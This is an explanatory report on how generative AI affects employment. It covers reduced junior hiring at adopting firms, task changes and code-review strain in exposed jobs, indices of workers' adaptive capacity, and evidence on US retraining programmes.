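The study counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", a person whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. It searched about 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the integrator jobs. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had advertised one, which is 3.7% of the firms, with 16% of the jobs. The definition misses firms whose staff use chatbots on their own initiative, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

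From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued to grow. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, also gave a fall of about 9%. The fall was concentrated in exposed occupations and came mostly from slower hiring.

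The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, which seems too soon for automation. The early start is even more surprising because the main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it posted its first integrator job in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test the reason directly, but they suggest that ChatGPT led firms to stop recruiting for work they thought AI would soon do.

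A second analysis aligns firms by the date they first advertised for an AI integrator. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is the best evidence so far that AI adoption, and not just the business cycle, is involved. But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did are larger than other firms and more often in technology or professional services. A firm that is restructuring might also both recruit an AI specialist and hire fewer juniors. The result doesn't show a national fall in junior jobs either, since other firms may have hired the people whom adopters turned away.

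### Why beginners would be affected first

The proposed mechanism depends on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the rules of a programming language or the standard clauses of a contract. Tacit knowledge, such as a sense that a client is about to leave, comes from practice. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at supplying codified knowledge. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little experience, and firms often give them work such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents.

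Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate 7,514 job titles for codified and tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for education, the result for older workers holds but the one for young workers doesn't, so the ratings can't separate the effect of codified knowledge from that of having a degree.

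The mechanism seems to conflict with experiments in which AI helped beginners most. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that those experiments gave everyone the same task. In a firm, juniors and seniors do different tasks, and AI can take over the juniors' tasks even if it would help a junior more than a senior with the same task. Juniors might replace the lost tasks with work that seniors used to do.

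To check, they compared the tasks listed in job ads from before and after ChatGPT's release at 1,000 sampled firms. At firms that adopted AI, tasks exposed to it became less common in ads for junior jobs but not senior ones, though the junior result was only marginally significant. They found no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior jobs. Under Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise, this pattern would mean that AI is removing the simple tasks from junior jobs and leaving work that fewer beginners can do.

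### Telling AI apart from an ordinary hiring slump

A slump also hurts beginners, so a fall in junior hiring alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. But AI and a slump should have different effects on other things economists can observe.

| Evidence | Ordinary slump | AI does junior work | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of new hires in exposed jobs | Little change | Falls | Falls in ADP records, but junior and senior advertisements fell in parallel |
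| Timing across firms | Follows the business cycle | Follows AI adoption | Follows adoption in the US study, no link to encouragement in Denmark |
| Tasks in junior advertisements | Much the same | Exposed tasks disappear | Some disappear at adopters |
| Hiring after demand recovers | Recovers in exposed jobs too | Stays low in exposed jobs | Not yet known |

The last row would be the most informative. If hiring picks up across the economy and firms recruit beginners for exposed jobs as they used to, the slump explanation will look right. Data on firms' output would also help, because a firm that hires fewer juniors but completes as much work has probably replaced their labour with something else.

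Remote work is common in the same occupations, so its effects are hard to separate from AI's. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for the fall in the junior share of hires in exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP records, exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not. The two teams used different data, and neither has explained what in the data causes the opposite results.

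### Jobs that nobody loses

An employer can reduce its staff in an occupation without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people to replace those who leave. Suppose a firm has 100 young analysts, 30 leave every year, and it used to hire 30 replacements. If it now hires 20, it will have 90 analysts after a year, with no layoffs. The ten beginners it would have hired don't know that they missed a job, and none of them counts as an unemployed analyst.

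This is displacement, but it doesn't show up in the usual warning signs. In the ADP records, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The employment gap between these jobs comes from hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory's survey evidence also points to slower entry by young people, without a clear rise in unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

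The fall in young workers' employment is also too small to show up in national totals. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 22- to 25-year-olds made up 7.4% of employment in its ADP sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so an 11% fall in their employment in those occupations lowers total employment in the sample by less than half a per cent.

If firms hire fewer beginners now, the supply of experienced workers would fall later, since someone with ten years' experience in 2036 has to start in 2026. An occupation that takes in 20% fewer beginners for five years will eventually have about 20% fewer experienced people from those years, unless others join later. A firm that cuts junior hiring saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced staff from its competitors, but this stops working if they cut junior hiring too.

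*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that AI that replaces entry-level work and helps experts is beneficial as long as the supply of expertise stays fixed. It may not stay fixed, because juniors would have less access to the most productive mentors and firms, which they learn from. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention a related argument by Garicano and Rayo that juniors in effect do routine work in exchange for training, so a firm that no longer needs the routine work has less reason to train them.

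Nobody has yet measured such a shortage. Some graduates may be learning the same skills at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, though the evidence is anecdotal. AI might also become able to do the experts' work before the shortage arrives. Hosseini and Lichtinger consider it possible that firms have overestimated AI. If so, junior hiring could recover, but the people who missed their first jobs in the meantime would still have less experience.

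## What changes inside exposed jobs that remain?

An employer that stops hiring beginners still keeps most of its staff, and their work can change a great deal without anyone losing a job. Employment records don't show these changes because they don't track what people do at work. The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark, where chatbots gave some workers new tasks without a measurable effect on pay or hours. More recent evidence comes mainly from software, where people now spend more time directing and checking AI.

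### New tasks at the same pay

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbots to official Danish records of earnings and hours. Their latest survey round, from late 2024, has responses from about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. An earlier version circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

People who had used chatbots at work saved about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. This estimate combines how often people used chatbots with how much time they said they saved on days they used them. The table shows some of the occupations.

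| Occupation | Working time saved | Users who report better quality | Users who report higher job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 70% | 29% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 53% | 31% |
| Customer support staff | 3.0% | 57% | 14% |
| Legal professionals | 2.6% | 54% | 20% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 56% | 19% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 32% | 13% |
| **All 11 occupations** | **3.0%** | **53%** | **20%** |

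Most of the saved time went back into work. About 85% of people who saved time spent some of it on other tasks, while 7% took more breaks and 6% had more leisure.

Chatbots also created new tasks for some workers. About 8% of users had taken on such tasks where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with about 17% where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them. Generating content, such as drafts and ideas, made up about 42% of the new AI-related tasks. Another 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and most of the rest involved fitting AI into existing work.

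Workers used chatbots much more when their employers supported it. Among workers whose employers provided no encouragement, tools or training, 41% had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily, compared with 93% and 28% of those whose employers provided all three. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so similar firms often differed in whether they encouraged chatbot use.

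Humlum and Vestergaard measured the effect of chatbots on pay by comparing users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but this gap existed before the release and didn't change afterward. Two years after the release, the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. The researchers also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day.

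This bound is tight enough to rule out that employers passed on the whole 3% time saving as higher pay, but not that they passed on half of it. Comparing users with non-users also can't reveal a change that affected both groups equally, though the researchers argue that such a change is unlikely to be large when users' own pay hasn't moved. A more serious limit is that the records end in December 2024, before AI agents had spread.

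Chatbot users did differ from non-users in one outcome. By December 2024, they were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them move into better-paid work. But people may also start using a chatbot because they have a lot to learn in a new job, and people often change occupation for higher pay anyway.

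### Teachers and customer support staff

Danish teachers got the least help from chatbots of the 11 occupations studied, and chatbots also created new work for them. Some teachers adapted exams because students could use AI, and others tried to detect chatbot-written homework. About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot at work still reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

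AI can change a job even if it does none of the job's tasks. For example, a teacher's work can change when students use AI, but an exposure score can't capture this because raters consider only what AI could do for the teacher.

Customer support staff described drafting replies with AI and checking its suggestions for accuracy and tone. Some also trained the company's chatbot by giving it questions and answers from cases they had resolved. This change in tasks might later lead to displacement, since each case they add may leave one fewer for a person to answer. So far, Humlum and Vestergaard have found no significant effect on customer support employment at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, but their estimates for individual occupations are imprecise.

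### Twice as many changes to check

Agents have gone furthest in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the company accepts it.

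Developers reached the goal after ten months. The average rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and they attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

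The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The next table combines these shares with the growth in volume for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
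| Reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The number of reviews with a written comment rose by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. Nearly all the additional changes received either approval without comment or no human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not reveal problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

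In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for code review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the amount of code to review. This is only a correlation, and teams with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI.

### Much more code, slightly more software

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measures how much of the extra code becomes finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. The figures below combine the effects of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

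| Stage | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

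The researchers' explanation is that people still have to do the later steps, such as reviewing changes, testing the product and deciding whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. For one stage of production, with equal weights chosen for illustration, it implies

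output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3).

If code and human work (reviewing and testing) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 while human work stays the same raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to no more than 1.26. But if code rose to 2.8 and people could also do twice as much reviewing and testing, output would rise to about 2.3. As in the O-ring model, the tasks AI doesn't do limit how much it can raise output.

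Employers can automate the later steps too, as the company that He and colleagues studied did with much of its reviewing. They also have other options while the bottleneck lasts. According to Eastwood, Demirer suggests smaller teams as an obvious first step, but also says that firms could move people to the later steps or take on more projects. Smaller teams would mean fewer jobs unless the firm created more teams.

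The gap may have other causes. Developers might put more features into each release, in which case the number of releases would understate the gain. AI might also write longer code than a person would for the same feature, so the volume of code would overstate it. Demirer and colleagues can't measure quality directly, but they did track new apps in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of the four, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. More code has not yet meant more software that people want, though users may also take time to find new apps.

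### A company where agents work more hours than people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, shows how far tasks can change within a job. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. That ratio doesn't measure the agents' share of the company's work, since one person can run several agents at once and may not use everything they produce.

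Output per person rose too. Engineers produced more code, sales staff closed more deals and the company processed more contracts. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that commits per engineer were 5.1 times their December 2025 level. It also reports that 192 engineers who had adopted agents went on to add much more code than 74 who hadn't, and that developers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. But engineers didn't adopt agents at random, so those who expected to gain most may have started first. Given the GitHub results, five times as many commits also may not mean five times as much useful work.

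People's attention has become the main limit on work with AI agents. About 80% of the time in interactive agent sessions was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have therefore started to build tools that show what the agents are doing. Such supervision rose from 10% to 22% of their work in about a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), this estimate comes from summaries of chats, so it is rougher than one based on records of working hours.

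Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, compares this with a lesson from 1980s safety research that automation gives people different work rather than less work. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

When hiring, managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a task. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

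Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, so juniors can be a smaller share of staff without being fewer in number. If technical staff also tripled, 21 juniors among 100 people would have become 42 among 300. That is twice as many juniors, though any given opening would have been less likely to go to one.

The same news report describes an administrative assistant who built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and the team's work moved towards coordination and planning. The assistant's job became more skilled, but Anthropic kept its clerical staff small as the company grew, so other people had fewer clerical jobs to apply for.

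Anthropic may not be typical of other employers. It makes the AI, its staff know how to use it, and it has more reason than most to reorganise work around it. A fast-growing company can also change how it works through new hires, while an insurer with a stable workforce would have to retrain or replace people. A well-known AI company can probably attract experienced applicants more easily than most firms too, which would reduce junior hiring even without agents. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers told the Guardian they had doubts about the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. The study is best read as a description of what one very heavy user of AI has done, and a possible early sign for other software firms.

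### Work that isn't on the list

An exposure score can include new tasks only after O*NET lists them. Lund and colleagues report that O*NET's maintainers have added, dropped and re-rated tasks across twelve quarterly updates since 2023. But scores from 2023 still use the older list. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who help build AI systems.

In the earlier example of an occupation with ten tasks and a score of 0.5, AI saves 14 hours of a 40-hour week. If the worker spends those hours checking AI's output and correcting the company's chatbot, 35% of the week goes to work that isn't among the ten tasks, but the score, working hours, pay and number of workers stay the same.

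Updating an occupation's task list can make its exposure score harder to interpret. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks and a score of 0.5. If its workers began using AI more, O*NET might add "checks AI output" as an eleventh task. If raters decided that AI couldn't speed up that task, the score would fall to about 0.45 even though AI use had risen.

Surveys such as the Danish one avoid this problem by asking people what new tasks they do. But these surveys have to be repeated to stay useful, and respondents may disagree about what counts as a new task.

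### Better work or harder work

Company records may show that two programmers have each doubled their output, even though their jobs have changed in different ways. One gives dull code to an agent and spends the time saved on design, which probably makes the job better. The other has to approve twice as many changes, with less time for each, which makes the job more intense.

The Danish survey gives some evidence that work has improved. About half of chatbot users reported better quality and nearly half reported more creativity, but only a fifth said they were more satisfied with their jobs. These figures count only reported improvements, so they don't show how many people found their work worse. Most of the saved time went into other tasks while pay stayed the same, which could mean more interesting work or just more of it. Official records of hours can't show which, because they don't measure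 how hard people work in an hour.

The signs of greater intensity are clearer at the company with the doubling target, where pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers were active on about one more day a month. The extra days explain an estimated one-fifth of the increase in output at most. Even that may be too high, because developers who produce more changes also leave more timestamps, which can make them appear active on more days.

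An employer can also monitor people more closely without making them work harder. The company set a target for pull requests per engineer, and its logs recorded how much AI-written code each developer accepted and how much their AI use cost. The researchers needed those logs to measure AI's effect, but a manager could use them to rank staff. Some employers already require workers to use AI. He and colleagues cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, and Shopify, an online retail platform that expects every employee to use AI effectively.

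## Can exposed workers retrain or move to other work?

"Retraining" covers two needs. People whose jobs AI has changed have to learn the new version, usually at work. People who have lost a job may have to prepare for another occupation, often with no employer to pay for it. Success with the first kind of training is weak evidence that the second will work.

Retraining remains common among firms in the New York Fed's region that have adopted AI, according to an August 2026 survey reported on its blog, Liberty Street Economics. Only 4% of service firms reported layoffs because of AI. Roughly a third of the firms that hadn't adopted AI said they lacked staff with the skills to use it well.

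It is less clear what such training should contain. *The Capability Ladder* (Memari and Rudolph, 2026) proposes that computing courses let students use AI but give credit for checking its work. In one sample assignment, students may have AI write a first draft of a program, but they must explain two of its errors, write their own tests and debug some code live. This matches software firms' shift towards reviewing AI's work, but the paper's pilot course was exploratory and didn't measure whether anyone got or kept a job.

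Workers who can't learn the changed job may need a new one, even if their occupation is growing. Papanikolaou's (2025) *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* describes research that followed the earnings of individual Americans between 1980 and 2010. Technologies that raised demand for an occupation still reduced the earnings of many people already in it, while newcomers gained. Older workers and those who earned more than their colleagues lost the most, probably because their skills were tied to the old way of working.

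### Measuring adaptive capacity

Adaptive capacity is how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates it for 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of the US workforce. Manning and Aguirre chose its four components because earlier research had linked each one to how workers fare after a job loss.

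| Component | How they measure it | Example of the earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median liquid wealth, minus unsecured debt and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses | People with more savings can search for longer |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills and activities of other occupations | Skills that were 10 percentage points more transferable went with earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller |
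| Local openings | Density of jobs in the areas where the occupation's workers are | In Sweden, people in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44 |

Manning and Aguirre combine the components by capping extreme values and then expressing each component as a number of standard deviations above or below the average occupation. They reverse the sign for age and take a simple average of the four. Suppose an occupation is 0.8 standard deviations below average on savings, 0.4 below on transferable skills and 0.2 above on local openings, and its share of older workers is 0.6 above average. Its average is (−0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6) ÷ 4 = −0.4. They then rank the occupations, so a final score of 0.25 means the typical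 worker in the occupation has more capacity to adapt than 25% of US workers. Like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories, the result is a ranking and doesn't measure how much a job loss would cost anyone.

Manning and Aguirre compare these adaptive capacity scores with the middle exposure score (β) of Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, these figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million. Exposed workers are therefore better placed than average to adapt, which fits their higher pay and education.

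The 6.1 million workers are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. About 86% of them are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion report from the Brookings Institution (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

This count is sensitive to how the study is done. In a version published as a book chapter, which covers 300 occupations instead of 356, Manning and Aguirre find only 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low capacity, out of 34.7 million highly exposed. Clerical workers are at the bottom in both versions, but the vulnerable group shrinks by nearly half.

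### A secretary and a software tester

Secretaries and administrative assistants have nearly the same exposure score as software testers, at 59% and 60% respectively. But secretaries are at the 14th percentile for adaptive capacity, while testers are at the 97th. There are also many more secretaries, about 1.7 million compared with 200,000 testers.

Exposed workers are generally better placed to change jobs, mostly because they have more savings. Across occupations, exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Exposed occupations also have slightly more workers over 55, which reduces this advantage.

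Savings help people wait for a job more than they help them find a better one. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't lead to noticeably better-paid jobs. Other studies, though, suggest that cash helps people find more secure work. A tester with a year's expenses saved is better off than a secretary with no savings, but may be no closer to a new career.

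### Whether high scorers recover better

The paper reports no test of the index on people who lost jobs in the past. It supports each of the four components with separate studies, but nobody has shown that the four together, equally weighted, predict recovery. The obvious test would be to give everyone laid off in 2015 the score of their old occupation, based on data from that time, and see whether the high scorers had recovered more of their pay by 2020.

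These scores may not predict well how workers fare after losing a job. Manning and Aguirre themselves cite a study in which people with a bachelor's degree lost about 20% of their wages after displacement, while those who hadn't finished high school lost 3%. In a Swedish study, by contrast, workers with more education had smaller losses. If the American result holds for AI, workers in some of the occupations that score best could see the largest wage losses, although they would also have more savings to draw on.

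Papanikolaou, who commented on an earlier draft, argues that the weights should come from evidence on how much each characteristic protects people. He would also try including home equity, since a house is many households' main form of saving. The index also oversimplifies age. A 25-year-old may find a new occupation more easily than a 60-year-old but has 40 years of future earnings at stake.

Any score of this kind may also miss most of what determines how well a displaced worker recovers. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, in *Adjusters and Casualties*, found that a small number of displaced workers suffer catastrophic losses while most recover quickly, and that observable characteristics explain only a small fraction of the difference. People of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same firm often fared very differently. Those who did well had moved quickly to a new industry,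 occupation or, especially, region. Those who did badly eventually made about as many moves, but later.

If age and education explain so little about individuals, an occupation's average will explain even less. The average also hides poorer workers in well-off occupations. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for job training, discusses a San Francisco Fed brief that finds more than 6 million highly exposed workers in lower-income households. Manning and Aguirre's similar figure covers a different group, because they count workers by occupation and the brief counts them by household income.

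The index is still useful for comparing occupations. For example, secretaries as a group would probably have a harder time than software testers. But the index is much less useful for deciding which of two laid-off people needs help.

### When many similar jobs shrink together

Most research on job loss studies events such as a factory closing, where the workers' occupation still exists elsewhere. Manning and colleagues say their index may therefore be most informative when job losses are isolated. If AI affects a cluster of related occupations, they say, the availability of jobs may matter more than workers' personal characteristics.

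The formula for transferable skills shows why. For each occupation, it averages the similarity to all the others:

transferability = sum of [jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)] ÷ sum of [jobs × (1 + growth)].

Here "jobs" is employment in a possible destination occupation, and "growth" is its projected growth over ten years. Suppose a secretary could move to either of two occupations with a million jobs each, one with a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.6. With no growth, transferability is 0.75. If the more similar occupation loses half its jobs, transferability falls only to 0.70. If both lose half, it stays at 0.75, because the loss cancels out of the numerator and denominator. The formula measures the average similarity of the remaining jobs, not their number. It also gives full weight to similarity to jobs that AI may affect next.

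Workers who change occupations also compete with the people already in them. In Koca's (2025) model, an exposed worker can limit a pay cut by switching to the next-best occupation, but the switch puts pressure on pay there. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerical workers moving into child care. Child care has low exposure, but its workers could still be affected.

Retraining itself can get crowded. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models a retraining system with limited places, instructors and advisers:

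completions per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, U is the number of displaced people trying to retrain, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding. The table uses made-up values, with a capacity of 100,000 a year and an uncrowded rate of one completion per person per year.

| People trying to retrain | Completions per year | Completions per 100 people |
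|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 63,000 | 63 |
| 300,000 | 95,000 | 32 |

As the wait for new work lengthens, some people leave the labour force, for instance by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. Levy Yeyati compares two transitions that eventually displace the same number of workers. The share of displaced workers who leave for good is 8% when the main phase of AI adoption takes 14.6 years and 26% when it takes 4.4 years.

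The 8% is set to match data on American job losers, but the 26% comes from the model and depends on the assumed retraining capacity. That capacity is set at the peak number of workers displaced per year in the slow transition, and a government that anticipated more displacement could add retraining places. A worker's chance of retraining depends partly on how many others need it in the same year, which an occupation's exposure score can't include.

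### What federal training did for pay

The main public training programme in the United States operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). It offers light help, such as job matching and careers advice, to millions of people and pays for occupational courses for a small minority. Two recent studies, on different questions, used its records.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied whether the courses raised pay. Of about 1.67 million training spells between 2012 and 2023, they could use only about 108,000, mostly because local offices often don't record occupations. They matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left the programme in the same year, and had come from the same broad occupational group with similar AI exposure. The two groups also had similar earnings before they entered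 the programme, although the researchers hadn't matched on earnings.

In the three quarters after the programme, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter, in 2010 dollars, than the workers they were matched with. This gain of about 14% is large for a training programme, but about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Exposed trainees who aimed for an "AI-intensive" occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than exposed trainees as a whole.

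The 29% penalty is not a reason to avoid learning about AI, because the study defines AI-intensive occupations as those with a high score on a 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning. Office clerks and cashiers score near the top. Someone who took a general office course would have counted as aiming for AI-intensive work even if the course never mentioned AI, so the penalty may partly reflect the poor pay of clerical jobs.

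In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain from training for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the increase to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. The first version put more weight on the tight labour market of those years, when employers were short of applicants. Both explanations could be right. But if the tight market explains much of the increase, training might help less in a wave of displacement, when the labour market would presumably be slack.

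The main weakness is selection, because caseworkers decide who gets a course. Hyman and colleagues think this makes the comparison more like a random one, but it could make it less so if caseworkers pick the people they think most likely to succeed. Randomised trials of earlier American programmes found no significant gains in employment or earnings, which is a good reason to treat the estimate of $3,000 a quarter with caution.

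### Whether participants left automatable work

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined whether the retraining programme moved people into work that machines were less likely to take over. It compared people's jobs and pay before and after about 23 million periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023.

Among participants with adequate records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Fewer than 5% had received any formal training. About three quarters of these trainees earned more afterwards in real terms, but only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones, compared with about 22% of people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call the difference slight, though the gap between 22% and 39% seems larger than that. Even so, most trainees didn't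 move to less routine work.

The pay gains in this study are poor evidence that training works. Trainees had been earning roughly half as much as other participants, and people often enter training just after an unusually bad spell, so some of them would have recovered anyway. The main figures come from before-and-after comparisons without a control group. They also exclude people who found no job, and only about 1% of the records list a usable occupation both before and after the programme.

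Jacobs and Canedy measured automation risk by how routine an occupation's tasks are. They deliberately avoided AI exposure scores, partly because a score doesn't show whether AI helps workers or displaces them, and high scores often seem to go with help that raises pay. Exposure is also highest in well-paid fields where the programme seldom places anyone, and they thought AI had hardly affected the labour market before 2023. The choice suits a study of the past, but it means that a warehouse worker who becomes a medical secretary may count as having escaped routine work while moving into an occupation with an AI exposure score of 62%.

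The two studies are compatible. Hyman and colleagues estimate what a course adds for the few people who get one, while Jacobs and Canedy describe what happens to everyone who enters the programme. A course could be worth $1,470 a quarter to the person who takes it even if most people in the programme go back to much the same kind of work.

### Help for trade-displaced workers and employer-led training

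The closest precedent for a government response to AI is probably Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Many regard it as a failure, but Jacobs and Canedy note that the benefits of its retraining can take years to appear. Both federal studies above follow people for a year or less, so they could miss such gains.

Wage insurance, which is part of the trade programme, has had more encouraging results than the programme's courses. It makes up some of the difference in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Research that Jacobs and Canedy cite suggests that it gets people back to work sooner and raises their total long-run earnings. Workers who take a job quickly keep learning instead of holding out, perhaps for a long time, for their old salary. But wage insurance can help only if a lower-paid job is available.

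Training also seems to work better when an employer or an industry with vacancies helps to design it. In the federal records, 71% of people in registered apprenticeships, and the same share of those in training customised for an employer, had a positive result on Jacobs and Canedy's combined measure of pay and routine work, compared with 58% of people with no training. Jacobs and Canedy also cite studies in which manufacturing certificates and other employer-linked courses often led to better outcomes than ordinary classroom training.

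Some of that difference must come from who gets in, since employers choose their apprentices. A matched comparison also favoured apprenticeships, but Jacobs and Canedy don't claim it proves cause and effect. The apprentices' success came from higher pay, with almost no change in how routine their work was. Apprenticeships also make up only about 1% of the training in these records. Still, the advantage is plausible, because apprentices have a job lined up before their training begins.

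### Choosing where to go

A person who retrains without an employer has to find a new line of work alone. A good one is open to newcomers nearby, pays enough to live on and preferably as much as the old job, and uses some of what the person already knows, because otherwise the training will take years. It also shouldn't be work that AI is about to affect in the same way.

For a secretary, these conditions conflict. The jobs with the most similar skills are other office jobs, but those are exposed too. In Manning and Aguirre's figures, exposure is 62% for medical secretaries, 75% for legal secretaries, 58% for receptionists and 50% for general office clerks. Registered nursing pays well and is less exposed, but it takes years to qualify. Nursing assistants can start much sooner, but their pay is low and they have few prospects of promotion. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40%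 of recent WIOA participants ended up in support jobs like this.

The jobs that federal trainees move into show which compromises people make. Before training, they most commonly worked as customer service representatives, followed by cashiers. Afterwards, 16.1% drove heavy lorries, 5.2% were registered nurses, 4.8% were licensed practical or vocational nurses and 3.1% were medical assistants. Lorry driving meets most of the conditions today, since employers are hiring, the training is short and the work has low exposure to language models. But self-driving lorries could threaten these jobs, and an exposure score for chatbots doesn't measure that risk.

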